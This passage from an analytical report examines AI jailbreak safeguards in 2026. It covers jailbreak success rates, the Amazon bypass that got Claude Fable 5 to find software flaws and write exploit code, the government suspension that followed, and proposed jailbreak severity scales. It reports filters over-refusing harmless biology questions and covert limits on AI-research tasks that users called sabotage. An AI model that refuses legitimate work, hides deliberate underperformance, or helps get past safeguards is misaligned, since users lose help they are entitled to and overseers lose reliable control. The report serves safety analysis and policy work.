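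Davies was talking about universal jailbreaks, so his result is a reason not to treat FAR.AI's zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as proof that these models have no such jailbreaks. The institute's testers could adapt their attacks and work with the developers over long periods, while FAR.AI measured what someone could find with public techniques and few resources.

### Newer models

FAR.AI tested the models in June and July 2026, and developers have since released newer ones. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, publishes results for many of them in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For three models released in November 2026, it gives the chance that a single attempt at a jailbreak succeeds:

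| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Attacks still succeed more often on Google's model than on OpenAI's, about twice as often in biology and up to four times as often in chemistry. We can't compare these figures with FAR.AI's to see how much Google has improved, because the attacks differ and this test counts a single harmful answer as a success. The rates also understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success in biology after 24 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 on Gemini 4 Neon.

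Averages like these also hide large differences between attackers. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 2.8% of attempts succeeded across all the models and tasks. About three-quarters of the 4,508 participants never succeeded, while the rest averaged 133 successes each.

xAI may have improved its safeguards considerably. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, put Grok 4.5 at the bottom of its security index when it added the model in August. A later table, in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, has Grok 4.7 in third place, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5. This is weaker evidence about weapons than a repeat of FAR.AI's test would be, because a general index can improve without much change in the areas that carry the most risk.

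Safeguards can also change without a new model, so a ranking can become outdated within weeks. SecureBio regularly runs the same 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that most results stayed flat between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

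### Moving to a weaker model

Differences between developers matter because an attacker can choose which model to use. If Claude refuses a request, the attacker can try Grok or Gemini, a problem known as displacement. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the security of the whole field therefore depends heavily on its least protected models.

Attackers blocked by one company's guardrails can switch to another model, so the benefit of guarding a model depends on how much more it can do than the best alternative they can reach. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI, a 6% chance with the best unguarded model and a 10% chance with a stronger model whose safeguards have failed. Perfect safeguards on the stronger model would reduce the chance from 10% to 6%. Reducing it to 1% would require perfect safeguards on both models.

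Each time attackers switch services, they risk attracting attention, and some will give up before they find a model that helps. But a developer normally sees only the attempts on its own models, so a person banned by one company may look like a new customer to the next. Organised groups can also share what they learn. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, discusses evidence that the militant group Boko Haram has trained members across its cells to jailbreak AI models.

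Open-weight models make displacement much harder to prevent, because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) lists five kinds of safeguard: filtering a model's training data, post-training, monitoring its use, controlling access and testing it before release. Once someone has a copy of the model, the developer can no longer monitor their use or cut off their access. Only the safeguards applied before release still protect against misuse, and a user can try to undo some of them with further training.

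For FAR.AI's test, Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write many of the harmful requests, and used its answers to build the rubrics. So a freely available model had already answered the questions that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused, although FAR.AI didn't check how accurate those answers were.

Open-weight models may also be close behind in ability. In July 2026 F5 Labs gave the open-weight GLM-5.2 a capability score of 51.1%, within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8, but a security score of 46.58, about half of Claude Sonnet 5's 93.08. The capability score is general, so the gap could be wider in biology and hacking, the skills that matter most for misuse. If it is, strong guardrails on the leading models keep the most dangerous help out of reach until an open-weight model catches up. That gives governments and DNA suppliers time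 to strengthen defences that don't depend on AI companies.

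## What happened when a bypass led to Claude Fable 5 being withdrawn?

Claude Fable 5 was offline from 12 June 2026, three days after its release, until 1 July. Amazon researchers had found a way past its cyber safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls, which limit who may receive a technology. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws.

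### Release on 9 June

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was the public version. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic had warned months earlier that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in critical software. Fable 5's classifiers therefore blocked risky cyber requests, and the system sent most of them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model.

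Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its guardrails. It had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break the guardrails. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, although the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

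Anthropic had also warned at launch that people would probably find some jailbreaks. It required 30-day retention of customer data so it could investigate them.

### The order of 12 June

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. According to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026), Amazon engineers gave their report to the US Commerce Department on 12 June.

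At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that day, Anthropic received a directive to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* attributes the controls to the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

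IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a source familiar with Anthropic who claimed that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI. The order was an odd response to a jailbreak, which works equally well for American and foreign criminals.

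### Was the bypass serious?

Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same day. It complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. After reviewing a demonstration of the technique, Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as few, minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass.

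Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) names some of those models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight of the other models Anthropic lists, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Kimi matters most to Anthropic's argument because it is an open model, so an attacker can run it without a developer's filters.

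This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have done. If Amazon happened to try it on software with easy-to-find flaws, weaker models would find the same flaws even if the technique also worked on much harder ones. To settle this, someone would have to test the technique on software with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it didn't describe such a test.

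Anthropic also didn't publish Amazon's report or detailed results from its own comparison. Its first statement mentioned only the vulnerabilities, and the exploit code came up in the later account.

The government has released much less evidence, and most of what we know about its reasoning comes from Anthropic and the press. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the concern as simple: if people can jailbreak a leading model into helping with cyber attacks, the wrong people could get that help.

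It was reasonable to take even a small bypass seriously, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, and only the safeguards kept the public from abilities that Anthropic itself considered dangerous. A bypass found within three days of release is evidence about how well those safeguards worked, even if the flaws it uncovered were trivial. Techzine, a technology news site, agreed with Anthropic that the bypass was minor and called the US response outsized, though it admitted knowing few specifics. It also pointed to a claim that Mythos had broken into classified systems for the National Security Agency within hours, which would help explain the alarm.

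Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This supports Anthropic's position, but it is the company's own summary and includes no test results. Strong safeguards can still have a gap. In July, Fable 5 held up in the tests behind *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but those tests looked for universal jailbreaks and couldn't rule out narrower ones like Amazon's.

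Anthropic also objected more broadly to the precedent, arguing that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so nearly all new releases would stop if one such jailbreak were enough to justify a recall. That seems right if the rule covers any jailbreak at all, but it isn't clear what rule the government was applying. Anthropic does think governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

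### A stricter filter and the return on 1 July

The government let Anthropic restore access in stages. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

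In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, it blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, and what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

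When the new classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. The classifier therefore does little to keep that help from attackers. It is useful mainly if the technique could also have given them access to more dangerous abilities, and Anthropic disputed that it could.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls these requests a "safety margin". Even before Amazon's report, it had made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It uses the margin to distinguish minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal ones. Minor jailbreaks only get answers that the system blocks as a precaution, while narrow harmful ones get help with a specific dangerous task.

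Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor. A large margin creates more opportunities for minor jailbreaks, because the more harmless requests a developer blocks, the more often someone can get past a block and receive an answer that another model would have given freely. Without a way to grade severity, each of these bypasses can look like a failure of the safeguards.

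### Why cyber requests are hard to sort

A filter for chemical weapons can start from a treaty's list of controlled chemicals, which very few people have a legitimate reason to make. Cybersecurity has no equivalent list, because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. For example, a program's maintainer and someone who wants to break into a company that uses the program could both paste in the same code and ask what is wrong with it, and the correct answer would be the same for both.

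The filter can't check who is asking or who owns the target. Penetration testers are hired to attack a client's systems and report the weaknesses, but anyone can claim to be one. OpenAI's monitor avoids this problem in biology by blocking the most dangerous laboratory help for everyone, but a similar rule in cybersecurity would block much of defenders' everyday work.

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers are supposed to distinguish:

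| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, taking stolen data out of a network | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
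| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Even the prohibited category includes some work that defenders do regularly, such as testing whether they can evade security software. Anthropic blocks this work because it helps attackers much more than defenders. Anthropic plans to keep blocking the high-risk category until it has better ways to restrict access to people it can trust.

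The line between the two kinds of vulnerability finding may be the hardest to draw, since it depends on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. An input filter can't determine this from the prompt, because nobody knows yet what flaws the code contains. An output classifier has a description of the flaw to work from, but it would still have to estimate how hard the flaw was to find. The line also moves whenever another company releases a better model. A large safety margin is an understandable response to this uncertainty, though it blocks a lot of ordinary work.

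Anthropic could avoid the problem by blocking all vulnerability finding, but it argues that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. It points out that the US government has long held the same view. The argument is weaker for exploits, which attackers can sometimes build from a public vulnerability report or from the patch that fixes the flaw, so Anthropic blocks the automatic writing of exploits.

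These categories complicate Anthropic's description of the Amazon bypass as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". The vulnerabilities fit the low-risk category, since other models could find them. But writing exploits is in the high-risk category, which includes even exploits that weaker models can also write. The code in Amazon's report was probably not dangerous, given how many models could reproduce it, but it seems to be a kind of output Anthropic wanted to block.

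### Anthropic's severity scale

Security teams grade ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but they had no agreed scale for jailbreaks when Amazon reported its finding. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, has five levels, from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

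An assessor scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different targets or tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could learn about it. The first criterion concerns skill in hacking and the third concerns skill in using language models, so a jailbreak could give experts valuable help and still be very difficult to operate.

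The scores add up to a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the jailbreak. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, scoring stops and the result is level 0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a well-known vulnerability from December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model back then to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, that would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell and the attacker would gain nothing.

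Techzine worried that Anthropic was writing rules for its competitors and noted that OpenAI was not among the named partners. It also doubted that Chinese developers of open models would follow an American framework.

### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware found it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write the framework.

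The Forum's framework scores four components from 0 to 3. The first two measure severity, and the other two measure how likely it is that someone will find and use the jailbreak:

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Offers nothing beyond existing models and tools | Makes the model about as capable of cyber attacks as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign |
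| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | Lets a novice carry out an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a lot of money, special access or specialised infrastructure to find | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest, so a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can't get a high rating just because it is easy to use. The floor presumably keeps a jailbreak with a very large capability gain from getting a low rating just because it is hard to find.

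Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to overwhelm a website with traffic. Attackers can already buy such attacks on the black market, so the jailbreak adds little. It would score higher if the model could launch a better attack than the ones for sale. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of zero can still be harmful, and that developers should handle it through their usual policies and security ratings.

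The two scales define the top score for capability gain differently. Anthropic's draft requires help that matches or greatly speeds up an expert, with severe consequences if misused. The Forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. A jailbreak of a model with modest hacking skills could therefore score differently on the two scales, because it might restore everything the model can do and still not be much use to an expert.

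Both scales measure what a jailbreak adds to existing tools, so they can be misleading about the overall danger. If a new open model can write the same malware as a jailbroken Claude, the score for jailbreaking Claude falls to zero, even though more people can now get the malware. This scoring makes sense for a developer deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but a government assessing the threat of cyber attacks would also need other information.

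According to Business Standard, the Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. It advises against relying on the framework until then.

### Scoring the Amazon bypass

The unofficial scores below illustrate how the Forum's framework might apply to the Fable 5 case. The first column applies if Anthropic's account is correct. The second applies if the technique could also have found vulnerabilities that other models miss.

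| Component | Anthropic's account | If it also worked on harder flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 2 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 3 |

The scope score is low because the report covered closely related tasks. Ease of deployment gets a 2 because press accounts suggest the technique took little skill, but an attacker would still have to turn the results into a working attack. Discovery gets a 3 because the press has since described the technique. It would have scored lower on the day Amazon reported the technique.

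The two cases have fairly similar totals, 6 and 8 out of 12, but the second could be rated much higher. The first stays at the bottom of the rating scale because its capability gain is zero, however easy the technique is to find and use. The dispute is therefore almost entirely about the capability gain, which testers could measure by comparing Fable 5 with other models on vulnerabilities of varying difficulty.

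That comparison takes time. Anthropic and the government spent more than two weeks reviewing the evidence, whereas the models went offline within hours of Amazon's report. The result also depends on who does the comparison. Anthropic tested the other models itself and had an obvious interest in finding no gain. A comparison by an independent body such as CAISI would be more convincing, but CAISI would need the technique, the target software and the other models ready at short notice.

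Anthropic has since promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to give it expanded early access to new models and their safeguards. It is setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock and has opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. These steps should speed up the next assessment. Early access may not prevent another dispute, though, because the US government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Neither scale specifies how severe a jailbreak must be before a government should take a model offline.

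## What do the guardrails cost legitimate users?

Most people a misuse filter blocks probably mean no harm. The best published filters refuse very few requests overall, but biologists, chemists and security researchers are refused far more often than other users. Developers offer some of these people looser safeguards if they pass vetting.

### Why most blocks hit harmless requests

Real attacks are so rare that most of the requests even an accurate filter blocks are harmless. In the system that *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested on live traffic, the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to a second check, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. Nobody knows how many attackers there were, so the illustrative example below assumes that 50 of 10 million exchanges are malicious, that the filter catches 45 of them and that it blocks everything it flags.

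| | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Total | 10,000,000 |
| Sent to the second check | 550,000 |
| Blocked | 5,000 |
| Blocked and malicious | 45 |
| Blocked and harmless | 4,955 |
| Malicious but missed | 5 |

This is a good filter, because it blocks nine in ten malicious exchanges and only about one in 2,000 harmless ones. A block raises the chance that an exchange is malicious from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 111, or 0.9%, but the user is still almost certainly innocent. For half of the blocks to stop attackers, the filter would have to block 1/110 as many harmless exchanges and still catch the same attacks.

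The result depends heavily on the assumed number of malicious exchanges. If there were 500 and the filter still caught 90% of them, 9% of blocks would stop an attacker. Some harmless users also ask for things the constitution forbids, perhaps out of curiosity, and a developer would count those blocks as correct. So the classifier would be wrong less often than the table suggests.

### Who gets blocked

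Filters can block users far more often than average when their legitimate work resembles the misuse being targeted. Sharma and colleagues ran their chemical-weapons classifiers on 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry. Claude refused 3.6% by itself, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the 0.38 percentage points they added on general Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues call these conversations benign, but the model that selected them only checked whether they were about chemistry, so a few may have deserved a refusal.

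Earlier results support this. The classifiers flagged 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions, and Anthropic's later probe flagged more harmless science than its external classifiers did.

Suppose, as a variation on the example, that 1% of the 10 million exchanges concern sensitive science and that these include all the harmless exchanges that are blocked. Users asking about sensitive science would then have about 5% of their requests blocked and everyone else would have none, although the average would still be 0.05%.

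This concentration also makes it harder to identify attackers by counting blocks. Someone who sends 100 requests, each with a 0.05% chance of being blocked, has about a 0.1% chance of two or more blocks. At the 3.4% rate for chemistry, that chance is 86%, so a rule that flagged accounts after two blocks would catch many chemists. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" in dual-use fields and acknowledges that its systems may flag valuable defensive work.

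### What biologists and security researchers report

After Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with its broad biology filter, users posted screenshots of blocked questions about how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly and about open questions in cancer research, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026). The screenshots don't show how often this happened. SecureBio's regular tests give a better idea of the scale for one Anthropic model, which still left more than four in ten harmless biology prompts unanswered in early November.

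In August, Anthropic reported that its rewritten constitution had cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same improvement more narrowly, as 85% fewer blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Professional biologists probably benefited much less, because Anthropic still deliberately blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design.

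Working scientists also complain that the filters are unpredictable. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes Claude Opus refusing to explain the basic term *k*-mer, which means a short stretch of genetic sequence, the same week it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. The blogger and a colleague, the molecular biologist Joshua Quick, then compared Claude with four leading open-weight models by asking about a laboratory method that removes human DNA from a patient's sample so that any microbial DNA is easier to study.

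Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer the clinical question on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and all the open-weight models answered it. Quick scored the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 85% and the answer from Opus 5 at 75%. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. Quick wrote the only question and was the only judge, so the scores can't be used to rank the models.

Digital Trends, again relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers' work at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. *Same vaccine question, three AI models, different answers* is a first-hand account that raises the question of whether the models could recognise good intentions. It would be hard for a filter to do so from text alone, because an attacker can describe the same intentions.

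Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cybersecurity defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* advises people doing even routine security work to "expect high fallback rates", meaning that a weaker model will often answer instead.

With Fable 5.1, users of the coding tool Claude Code should see about 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber filters per session. Part of that drop comes from Anthropic now letting the public model look for software vulnerabilities, so the figure doesn't mean the classifier makes 60% fewer mistakes.

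### What happens after a block

When a filter blocks a request in Claude's apps, many users still get an answer, but a worse one from an Opus model. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the blocked request is still in the conversation, switching back can trigger the filter again. Developers who use Claude through its programming interface have to set up this fallback themselves, and until they do, a blocked request stops.

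Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests. If a biology classifier stops a request before Claude has written anything, the user still pays for it. Anthropic says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that the categories it bills this way have its lowest false-positive rates.

One set of test scores from Anthropic gives a rough measure of how much performance users lose. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general coding test, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Some of the five-point gap could be chance, but Anthropic says the safeguards probably lowered Fable's results. The loss would presumably be larger on security work.

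Users can at least see these switches. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable 5 originally also had hidden limits on its use for AI research, which Anthropic withdrew a day after launch, when researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A hidden limit is worse for an honest user than an open refusal, because the user can't tell whether the model is bad at the task or has been limited, and has no reason to try another model. Anthropic now lists some AI development work among the requests that visibly switch to Opus.

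### Access for vetted users

Better classifiers can reduce mistakes, but they can't help someone whose work the developer blocks on purpose. For these people, developers have set up trusted-access programmes, which check who users are and what they do before loosening the safeguards.

OpenAI's programme for security work, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on OpenAI's ordinary models. The Astra card reports how many tasks models completed with and without it:

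| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

A proof-of-concept exploit is code that shows an attacker could use a flaw, which helps defenders decide what to fix first. Astra can write such an exploit in 92% of these tasks, so an unvetted defender loses nearly all of that help. With Blue, both models also completed every task that involved finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities.

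These numbers also affect how to read Astra's advertised abilities. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports a perfect score on ExploitBench but notes that its Astra results were obtained with Daybreak Blue access, not the standard product.

Blue still blocks most advanced offensive work. With Blue, Astra fully completed 3.5% of the requests in OpenAI's test of advanced cyber tasks. Daybreak Red, the higher level, uses a special model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to SiliconANGLE, that model completed 95% of the advanced requests, compared with 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue and 1.5% for Sol without Blue.

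SiliconANGLE also writes that Blue doesn't help determine whether a newly discovered flaw is exploitable. This seems to conflict with the 90% in the table, unless SiliconANGLE is referring to more difficult exploits than those in OpenAI's test.

A more permissive model can perform worse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, the more permissive model, did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports.

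Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. When it released Fable 5.1, the cyber programme offered some Opus and Sonnet models with looser safeguards, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos. The life sciences programme had enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government. OpenAI also has two programmes, including one for biology that is open only to organisations. It keeps monitoring vetted users in both and still blocks the most dangerous requests.

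### Stolen accounts and unequal access

Attackers have reason to steal trusted accounts, which offer much of what a jailbreak would without the work of finding one. OpenAI's threat model includes compromised accounts and trusted users who go beyond their approved work. Individuals must turn on OpenAI's Advanced Account Security to use Daybreak Blue, or they get only standard access.

The risk of account theft grows with the size of the programme. If each trusted account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, a programme with 100 accounts has about a 10% chance of at least one theft that year. With 10,000 accounts, it would have ten on average. Stronger account security lowers these numbers but doesn't stop vetted users from misusing their access. The monitoring and the remaining blocks are meant to limit the damage in both cases.

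Keeping the programme small is safer, but it excludes people with a good reason to be in it. Fortune (2026) reports that the first group with full access to Astra's cyber abilities included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders can't check whether it chose them well. Fortune also reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a reason to favour large customers.

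Access can also depend on where a user works. At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. Quick, the biologist whose question Opus 5.5 refused, works at the University of Birmingham in Britain, so he couldn't have used it. OpenAI lets individuals apply for cyber access, which should help independent researchers and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. But applying to an access programme doesn't make sense for someone who just wants to know how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly.

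### Monitoring and privacy

Misuse monitoring also reduces users' privacy somewhat. To catch a request that is disguised or split into parts, a monitor may have to read the whole conversation and any attached files. In the earlier example, if staff reviewed all 5,000 blocked exchanges, they would read 4,955 harmless ones to find 45 attacks. Some of the harmless exchanges would contain medical details or unpublished research.

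Many businesses have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. A classifier can work under such an agreement if it checks each request and then discards it. Detecting an attack spread over several sessions is much harder, because the developer needs some record of earlier sessions to compare. Investigating a new jailbreak is also much harder without stored data, which is why Fable 5 originally came with 30-day retention.

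Agreements not to retain data also make mistakes harder to correct. When OpenAI's misalignment monitor stops a conversation, the company can't always explain why in detail, partly because of these agreements. Customers with the strictest privacy protections may therefore have the least information for challenging a wrong decision.

Anthropic's proposed solution is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which the customer stores the data on cloud infrastructure it controls. By default, the customer's own staff do any human review. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026.

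This should work well against a rogue employee or a stolen account, since the customer wants to catch both. It would work less well if the customer itself were malicious or careless. Anthropic might also learn more slowly about new jailbreaks if customers review the evidence themselves. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention, which limits Anthropic's ability to investigate misuse. The system is only for businesses, and individual subscribers have no equivalent.

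### Are the costs worth accepting?

The case for strict filters is that the harms are very unequal. Anthropic argues that blocking a biologist causes frustration, while misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic. It also says the realistic alternative to a broad filter was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. In the earlier example, the filter blocks 110 harmless exchanges for every attack it stops. If each block wastes ten minutes, users lose about 18 hours per attack stopped, which is a very small harm compared with even a minor act of terrorism.

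Most malicious requests would never lead to a working weapon, and a blocked attacker can try another model, so blocking a request doesn't necessarily prevent an attack. Blocking a legitimate user may waste only ten minutes, but it could also delay work on an outbreak or leave a software flaw open for longer. The Journal's reporting suggests that OpenAI's executives took these harms seriously, since they were reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions whose answers public-health workers and drug researchers rely on.

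Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 designed proteins that attach to chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Nearly 50% of its designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic calls typical. Researchers outside the access programme can't get that help from Fable 5.1, because its safeguards send molecular design to Opus.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons and argued that governments should be able to block unsafe models. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, Cremieux accepts that Amodei didn't ask for export controls on strong models but suggests that such comparisons encourage them. That is a reason for companies to describe the danger carefully, but it doesn't show whether a particular filter is too strict.

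The strongest argument against a broad filter is that open-weight models will answer many of the same questions. Where they answer just as well, a block mostly inconveniences honest users. That was true of Quick's question and is surely true of school biology. The argument doesn't extend to the most advanced biology, where Anthropic says Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they couldn't find elsewhere. A strict filter makes much more sense there, especially if qualified researchers can get access in a reasonable time.

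Much of the burden on ordinary users may also have been avoidable. Anthropic cut its biology blocks by 85% within weeks, and in its tests the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. However, it didn't publish how many attacks the old and new versions each stopped, so outsiders can't tell whether the change weakened security.
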